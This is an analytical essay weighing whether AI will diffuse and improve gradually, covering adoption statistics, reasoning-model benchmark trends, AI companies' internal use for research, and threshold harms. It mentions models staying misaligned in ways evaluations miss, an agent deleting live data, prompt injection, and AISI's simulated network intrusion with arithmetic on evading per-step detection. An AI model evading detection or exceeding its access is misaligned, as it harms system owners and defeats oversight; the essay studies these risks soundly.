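Both sides expect AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as the best people. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to develop through a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the speed of progress.

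The statement most directly qualifies the assumption that people notice failures and trace them to their causes. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways evaluations don't detect. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They still disagree about whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI.

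Both sides also say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. This qualifies the assumption that organisations deploy AI in stages, because the statement presents caution as something people have to insist on, whereas the paperclip-robot example presents it as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI eventually, once there is rigorous evidence that it is safe.

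The assumption that harm comes through deployment also needs qualifying. Narayanan and Kapoor expect external limits to slow self-improvement, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Both sides want developers to tell the public quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control. They also want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training, before any customer uses them.

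The statement does not discuss whether small failures resemble large ones. Its main point about whether correction can keep up with rising stakes is that secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination. Its position on critical systems could slow gradual disempowerment if governments enforced it, but that position applies only to current AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits like this to be stopgaps, because the more people lose by complying with a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get around it.

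## Whether AI reaches consequential uses slowly enough to learn from

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed in 2025 that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They still disagree about how quickly AI is moving into work where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, while the AI Futures Project thinks AI may be "the fastest-spreading technology ever". They disagree partly because they count different things: who has access to AI, how often they use it, how much of their working time it takes up, and which decisions they let it make.

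### What the adoption figures count

The largest adoption figures measure how many people use AI. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. This self-reported count includes people who make only one minor request a week, such as asking for a recipe.

Use by firms is much less common. About 18% of US firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to answers to a US Census Bureau question discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Eight months is too short a period to predict later growth. If the share keeps gaining half a percentage point a month, half of US firms will use AI by early 2031, and if it keeps growing by the same proportion, half will by spring 2029. Either would be fast compared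 with electrification, but a firm can count as a user without changing much about how it works.

Access is also weak evidence of which features people use. According to the AI as Normal Technology guide, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used its reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on any given day almost a year after OpenAI released them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as evidence of slow diffusion. But they also report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose the model for the user. People had been slow to change their habits, and now they didn't have to. Developers therefore have some control over at least one of the limits on the speed of diffusion.

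The Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on an August 2024 study for its figures on working time. At that point, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to a 25% improvement in each hour of use. It also found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people used each technology. Both objections are fair, but the study is now over two years old.

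Hours are also a poor measure of how much is at stake. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the tariffs that the US government announced in April 2025. The formula behind them made little mathematical sense, but people got the same formula from four popular AI models when they asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI, so the example is unproven. If an official did get the formula from a chatbot, one session would have shaped a decision affecting dozens of countries, and it would not have shown up in statistics on work hours.

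### Doctors, lawyers and officials who don't ask permission

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes work is their list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what people will do, such as commit another crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag to safety, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

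The AI Futures Project considers these products relics of the 2010s. A hospital needed official approval to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can use a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of its members, a doctor, says he and his colleagues often ask the AI whether there is anything wrong with a treatment plan.

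Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from American Medical Association surveys, in which about 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. A majority used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The two sources seem to have used different questions at about the same time, so the gap between 12% and 76% mostly reflects different definitions of a clinical decision, not growth. Neither figure is recent enough to show what doctors do in 2026.

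As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it seems sensible to ask even an unreliable system for a second opinion. Suppose a doctor misses 10% of serious problems and a chatbot catches half of those, so only 5% go unnoticed. If the doctor starts to rely on the chatbot and misses 20% alone, and the chatbot still catches half, 10% go unnoticed and the benefit disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing over their decisions. Those rules give doctors a reason to be careful, but they don't help anyone measure whether doctors have become less careful.

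It is also unclear who would learn from the mistakes. Researchers could evaluate Epic's sepsis tool because hospitals had records of both its alerts and what happened to the patients. If a doctor consults a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has no record of the advice, and a resulting error looks like any other error by a doctor. Lawyers' mistakes are easier to find when they appear in court filings, since judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to check those, and they have caught some lawyers citing cases that an AI had invented. A mistake in a contract would be harder to find if nobody disputed the contract for ten years.

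The AI Futures Project also cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. These figures are second-hand, and they don't separate harmless uses from serious ones, so an official who uses AI to summarise a memo counts the same as one who asks a chatbot whether to refuse someone's benefits.

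Informal use fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of diffusion, in which one person's decision counts as adoption, though it fits the paperclip-robot example less well. A doctor who first asks a chatbot about drug names and later asks about difficult diagnoses is moving from small jobs to large ones, as in that example. But the doctor has only a personal impression of how well the earlier answers turned out, and a colleague may start with the difficult diagnoses.

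### How much authority people give AI

Narayanan gave a more precise account of the limits on authority in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running automatically. A doctor's chatbot is general-purpose and helps with high-stakes work, but the doctor makes the decision. Conventional trading software does high-stakes work automatically, but it does only one kind of job.

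He thinks the obstacle is reliability. His group tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly 24 months, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. They measured reliability by whether an agent performs consistently, copes with small changes in its surroundings, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can undo. Consistency matters because an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can use it for those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which leaves only a 3% chance of completing ten in a row.

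This is a good reason to expect firms to keep people in charge once they understand the problem. But Narayanan also says that many companies rushed to automate their processes and are only now recognising the limits, for example after an agent deleted live data. These companies learned from failure, as the normal-technology view predicts, but only after giving the agent access to something important, and the view expects the learning to come first. The two-out-of-three rule is therefore a better guide to which uses will last than to which ones firms will try.

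### Whether the most aggressive adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Cotra and Narayanan discussed the same disagreement more carefully in their 2025 conversation. Cotra accepted that AI will take a long time to replace every job, because that depends on the slowest adopters in fields such as medicine and law. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would occur, which depends on the fastest adopters.

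Early disasters can happen even if most firms are cautious. Suppose 1,000 firms could each give an important job to an untested agent, and 99% of them decline in any given year. Ten firms would still take the risk each year, even though a survey would correctly show that most firms are careful.

How much this matters depends on how far the harm spreads. If a failure damages only the firm that caused it, the other 990 firms can learn from the ten reckless ones without being harmed themselves. Cruise's troubles with self-driving cars were useful to its competitors in this way. But if a reckless firm runs software that millions of people depend on, other firms' caution won't protect those people. Attackers are the extreme case because, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, they can skip organisational adoption altogether.

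So the critics seem right about when the first serious failures could happen. Their case is weaker if they mean that the whole economy will move as fast as its boldest firms, since those firms can't reorganise everyone else's hospitals and factories. Competition could still push other organisations to move faster. Cotra asked Narayanan whether people might end up as chief executives in name only, letting AI make every decision because their competitors did. He said we were "definitely headed for that world", though gradually and over decades, and he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. In the 2026 keynote he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian whether or not the AI is aligned, and said that avoiding irresponsible deployment would take hard work and politics. The two scenarios aren't identical, but the keynote gives much less support to the idea that organisations are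 careful by default about handing authority to AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they offer no reason to think that armed forces will adopt it in safe stages. AI companies are a harder case for them, because a company that builds a model can start using it before anyone outside knows it exists.

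### AI companies as their own first users

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions leave it unclear whether this counts as deployment. By their definition, a firm adopts a model when it decides to use it, so an AI company's internal use looks like deployment. But they also contrast deployment with development, and using a model to write training code for its successor is development.

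Internal use poses a problem for the normal-technology view whether it counts as deployment or development. If it is deployment, proponents can still say that harm comes through deployment, but that deployment hardly happens in stages. A company may immediately use a new model on its most sensitive systems, where only employees see how it behaves. If internal use is development, then harm can come from development, as the incidents during training and testing in 2026 also suggest.

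In 2025 Cotra suggested looking inside AI companies for signs that this was becoming a serious problem. She asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind about how suddenly the effects could reach everyone else if these companies were rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas of their work, with AI reaching the level of a team leader, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. He said that would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

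Anthropic has since published a figure that resembles part of this test. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. The figure is self-reported, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. It covers only research and development, whereas Cotra also asked about procurement and money. It probably doesn't meet her test, but it is a large change in the direction she described.

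The trend is also hard to extrapolate. Going from 1% to 26% in six months means doubling about every five and a half weeks, and two more doublings would take the share past 100%. Growth has to slow down, but the figures don't show whether that will happen at 30% or 95%.

Outsiders mostly learn about internal use when a company chooses to mention it. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, doesn't mention this.

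### How much AI research AI can do

Kirgis and colleagues ran one of the few independent tests. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing power and web access. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

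The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed promising ideas, similar to those in the original papers, and then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their credit. They also had other AI systems review their drafts. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

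Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on this question. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and released what material they could so that others can judge it. They also plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

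This result is compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks with a score to improve, such as training a small language model faster, and much of the work Claude leads may be of that kind. The agents in the study also worked alone for six days. A supervisor could have told them within minutes that they had money left or were pursuing a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people are still necessary for open-ended research, but weaker evidence about how much a supervised agent speeds it up.

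Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the parts of a process AI can't do will limit its overall pace. If AI did the work that takes up 26% of research time a hundred times faster and the rest stayed the same, research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. If that share were 90%, research would be about nine times as fast. The argument is strong while people do most of the work but weakens as their share shrinks, so it is least reassuring in the situation that worries the AI Futures Project.

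Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself, so that AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. In their basic model, this depends on how much the rate of discovery changes when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or, more often, harder, while better algorithms produce better models, which help to find further improvements. If these two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates, and if they raise it by less, growth gradually slows. With invented values of 0.4% for the first effect and 0.5% for the second, growth slows, but raising the second to 0.7% makes progress accelerate.

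Using real data, they calculate that for the loop of AI speeding up AI research to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to research that is 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain compounds to four times. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future. They call this a rough calculation, and it depends on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which may be wrong.

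Progress could be fast even below the threshold, because the definition holds researchers and computing power fixed while companies keep adding both. Models used internally could still improve faster than outsiders can respond. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might get much better at AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. Narayanan would then be right that the economy changes gradually, and he said in his keynote that nothing a company does in a laboratory could put everyone out of work. But employment figures would be a poor warning of what was happening inside the companies.

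Cunningham and colleagues most want AI companies to publish how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's 26% figure is close to the last of these, but AI can lead a piece of work without making a technical advance, and outsiders would need the underlying records to check whether it did either.

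## Whether capabilities jump, tested on the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

Narayanan told Cotra that he expects AI progress to be continuous by default, and he relies on this when he predicts that there will be plenty of warning. The arrival of reasoning models is the best recent test of that expectation. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, so there are now two years of results.

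People use "jump" for several things that can happen separately. A model can score far higher than its predecessors on one test without being much better at anything else. A single release can beat the preceding trend across many kinds of task. The trend can also become steeper and stay that way, which adds up to a large change even if no single release is surprising. The effect on society can be sudden even if capability has risen gradually, for example when a company switches hundreds of millions of users to a better model on the same day. Only a sudden social effect directly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, but faster progress of any kind leaves institutions less time to prepare.

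### How reasoning models differ from earlier ones

Earlier chatbots learned mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Developers then trained them on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, and the finished chatbots started each reply immediately.

To make a reasoning model, developers add much more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They give the model problems with checkable answers, such as a maths question or a program that must pass certain tests. The model writes out its working and an answer many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct ones. The model can then use more computation on a hard question by writing longer working, so a developer can get better answers without training a new model. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026),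 acknowledges that these changes came within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, having also trained it through reinforcement learning to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, call this o3's key innovation.

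### A small step and a much steeper slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that models from different years can be compared. A point has no meaning by itself, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, which rises by 6 points a year, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which rises by 14.

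| Model | Release | Index score | Older trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 | −1.1 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.6 | +3.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 134.9 | +4.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | +11.6 |

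For o3 and GPT-5, the older trend is an extension of Epoch AI's line, which stops in February 2025.

The best score on the index rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then by almost 6 in the 12 weeks before o1-preview. Whether this counts as a jump depends on where the comparison starts. GPT-4 was unusually good for its time and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. Measured against the older trend, o1-preview was no more surprising than GPT-4. Its score was also within Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next model without reasoning, which went up to about 138. The full o1 is stronger evidence of a jump, because it scored almost 143 in December, when the top of that range was about 139.

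The two trend lines are 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The reasoning trend's steeper slope had added as much as this initial step after about seven months, and by June 2026 it accounted for roughly three quarters of an 18-point gap. A year after o1-preview, the reasoning trend had reached a level that the older trend would not have reached until the summer of 2027. A government that had used the older trend to schedule a safeguard for that level would have been about two years late, even though most of the extra progress came gradually.

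Nobody knows whether the older trend would have continued without reasoning models. Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so comparing the two trend lines partly means comparing earlier years with later ones. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The method may explain some of that gap, because a fitted trend that can change slope but can't jump has to change slope early to reach the later scores. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older one in February 2024.

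For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best across those three, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did so suddenly.

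The acceleration may not be general either. The three measures that show it concentrate on maths and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its scores best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

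### How long a task AI can finish

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR tests mostly software and research tasks.

Across models since 2019, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. For models since 2024 alone, it doubled every 89 days, or grew 17-fold a year. The longer period includes the recent models, so comparing the two rates understates how much growth sped up. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, GPT-4o's was about 5 minutes 14 months later, and o3's was about two hours 11 months after that.

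These rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set of tasks, the horizon since 2024 doubled every 109 days, which is 10-fold growth a year instead of 17-fold. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. It estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 170 to 729.

A measure like this could still provide warning of a jump, but only if METR tests the model soon enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the group may not measure a model until some time after its release and may skip some models. Narayanan said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be too little measurement, so a shortage of staff to run tests is a weakness in his argument.

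### Why scores on single tests jump more

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that people usually find easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to ARC Prize, o1-preview scored 18%. In December 2024, an unreleased version of o3 scored 75.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes as a "genuine breakthrough". François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, called o3 a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024).

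Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that running o3 in its cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. With about 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5% on the main test. If cost rose in proportion, each puzzle cost about $2,900. Data Phoenix later estimated a much higher cost of around $200 per puzzle for the cheaper setting, which would put the expensive one at about $34,000 per puzzle. The extra computation added only 12 percentage points to the score, so the cheaper setting had already achieved most of the improvement.

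These costs suggest that expensive early systems can give warning of a jump. Cotra proposed to Narayanan that researchers build agents too slow and expensive to sell, to see early what cheaper ones would soon do. The December test of o3 was similar, and came about four months before the public release. ARC Prize later reported that the public version was a different model, so the warning was imprecise.

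The jump did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2025. Data Phoenix gives estimated scores of 4% for the cheaper setting of o3 and 0.3% for R1. People could still solve the puzzles without training. Designers of new tests choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have room to rise.

Steady progress can also produce a sudden rise on one test. Epoch AI's maths index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

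*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *a* is 0.5, a value invented for illustration, a model 4 points below the question's difficulty answers correctly 12% of the time, and one 4 points above does so 88% of the time. At 14 points a year, models gain those 8 points in seven months.

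Researchers had a similar dispute before reasoning models existed. In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has 30 symbols and counts as correct only if all 30 are right. If accuracy on each symbol rises from 90% to 99%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 4% to 74%.

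Schaeffer's argument is a good reason not to infer a jump in general capability from one chart. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate, because a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. A user or victim could then experience a real jump even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

The latest example is ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. Yet on the Epoch index, Opus 5 was only 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, released five and a half months earlier. That is almost exactly the trend of 14 points a year. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. So changing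 the software around a model can also produce a large jump, even when the model stays the same.

### What followed in use and in harm

Very few ChatGPT users chose reasoning models before GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, so these models did not immediately change how most people used AI. This delay supports the distinction between capability and diffusion. The way it ended supports the distinction less, because a change to the default settings gave many people at once the capability that had accumulated over 11 months. Slow adoption can therefore delay a jump in use without making it gradual.

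People who pay for AI may have responded sooner. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. But combined growth could speed up without any company growing faster than before. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. For example, if one company with revenue of 100 grows 3.5-fold every year and another with revenue of 10 grows 10-fold, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold over three years.

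No disaster followed o1-preview, and the best-known failures of autonomous agents came almost two years later, with much more capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that this fits their view, which predicts that capability can accelerate without sudden changes in society. However, the first reasoning models were too weak to do enormous damage, whatever users did with them. An equal jump in capability could have very different consequences if it started from a more capable model.

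How sudden progress seems also depends on how often companies release models. GPT-5 disappointed many users, although Epoch AI found large benchmark improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If OpenAI had kept every model in between for internal use, outsiders would have seen the same progress as a single 24-point jump. This fits Narayanan's remark that continuity depends partly on people's choices, since a company could make progress discontinuous for everyone else by withholding its models.

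### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects however fast capabilities advance, so they don't count a breakthrough as evidence against their view. Rapid changes in how organisations work would contradict it. This seems a reasonable standard for the economic argument, because people can wait for employment and productivity figures. It is much less satisfactory for safety, because if only a sudden increase in harm could count against the expectation of gradual harm, people would discover the mistake too late to prepare. The safety argument needs to be testable earlier, and some of the evidence has to be about capability.

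Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not clearly beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting. They think forecasting is unlike chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a decisive advantage. They expect expert teams with simple tools to get close to the lowest error that the available data allow. A large, lasting lead for AI would be evidence against this view. But they also expect AI to improve people's forecasting, so a fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the human team could use.

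In his 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan named several developments that would change his mind. He said it would be "super convincing" if a small engineering team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also wanted to see whether AI could learn, entirely or mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to a client. If training on games carried over to open-ended work, that would count against his claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development.

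ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet this test, because succeeding in an unfamiliar game falls far short of handling a client. The acceleration was concentrated in maths and programming, which slightly favours Narayanan's view because it suggests skills learned on checkable problems may not have carried over equally well to everything else.

Narayanan also described a much smaller test. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it move first, so he always wins. When he asked one model why he was so good at the game, it suggested that he could read robot minds. The reasoning model o3-mini identified that he was choosing moves to counter its own, but it still showed confusion about taking turns. He doubted that better reasoning could make up for a poor understanding of context, but said that experimental evidence to the contrary would shift his views.

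Cotra's clearest proposal was a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. It would send emails and book flights well enough that she and Narayanan would want to use it. Narayanan agreed that this would be "a big shift". He listed obstacles including unreliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email take control of an agent. He said his evaluation would change significantly if developers overcame all of them within one or two years, even for one application.

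Narayanan himself says this has not happened. In May 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* started from a similar observation about AI agents at work. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan still considered reliability the main obstacle to automating high-stakes work with general-purpose agents. METR's long time horizons do not contradict him, because they are measured at a 50% success rate, and few people would accept that rate from an assistant that books their flights.

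But Narayanan is judging his own theory, partly with reliability measurements from his own group. He and Kapoor have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, which would help other people check his judgment (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). A more direct test would be to give an assistant to several hundred people for a month, count the wrong bookings and unwanted emails, and see how many people kept using it. An assistant that passed in 2027 instead of 2026 would miss the deadline in the conversation, but that would still be early for a theory in which the large changes take decades.

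## Whether serious harm can appear without smaller incidents before it

Threshold harm is near zero until a capability passes some level and serious soon after. Usefulness can follow the same pattern. A personal assistant has to get every step right to book a flight, so it can improve steadily for years without being much use and then become useful within months. An AI can improve in the same way at an attack that works only if every step succeeds. This is a problem for the normal-technology view because the small failures that people are supposed to learn from may never happen. Even a heavy-tailed distribution of severity might produce two or three minor incidents before a very large one.

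### How steady progress can produce a sudden danger

Suppose an attack takes 32 independent steps, an AI system has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*³².

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps finished | Chance that all 32 succeed | Expected successes in 10 attempts | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts |
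|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% | 0.01 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 0.3 | 343 |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 1.9 | 1,937 |
| 98% | 23 | 52% | 5.2 | 5,239 |

Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 90% halves the failure rate per step but makes a complete attack 43 times as likely. Somebody who counted victims would therefore see almost none at first and then a rapid rise, even though the system's skill at each step had improved gradually.

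How much warning the public gets also depends on how many people attempt the attack. Even at 80% reliability, about eight of 10,000 attempts would succeed, so victims and police would learn about this kind of attack while it still almost always failed. If there were only ten attempts, probably none would succeed until reliability had passed 90%. Threshold harm is therefore most likely with attacks that few people attempt.

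The calculation is too simple in several ways. Attackers can often retry. If a system has an 80% chance at each step, one independent retry raises that to 96%, and raises its chance of completing the 32-step attack from 0.08% to 27%. Steps also differ in difficulty. A system might find 31 of them easy and the last very hard, so that its chance of completing the attack depends almost entirely on the last step. The number of steps also depends partly on how someone divides up the work. With a 90% chance at each step, an attack divided into nine steps has a 39% chance of success, compared with 3% for one divided into 32.

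Real targets also have defenders, and the same arithmetic can work in their favour. If they have a 10% chance of catching the attacker at each step, they stop 97% of attacks, even if the attacker never makes a mistake. Each retry also gives the defenders another chance to catch the attacker. But if a stealthier attacker cuts that 10% to 2%, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 3% to 52%. Gradual improvement by attackers could therefore quickly defeat a defence that has worked for years.

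### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test with this structure, called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

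Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the later version was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

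These results fit the simple calculation fairly well. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% reliability per step, counting any retries within an attempt, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to about 97.6%, so the failure rate per step roughly halved. The calculation predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish 21% of the time and Mythos Preview 46%, but they finished 0% and 30% of the time. Chance could explain both gaps, but so could some of the later steps being harder than average.

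AISI's testers could see models getting closer to completing the attack. Opus 4.6 got halfway through but never completed it. The public would have seen no harm from this progress, because an AI that always fails to reach the database doesn't steal any data. The difference would be smaller in a real network, where an intruder who gets halfway may already have done some damage or set off an alarm. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Succeeding in a real attack therefore probably takes more capability than passing the test, but nobody has measured how much more.

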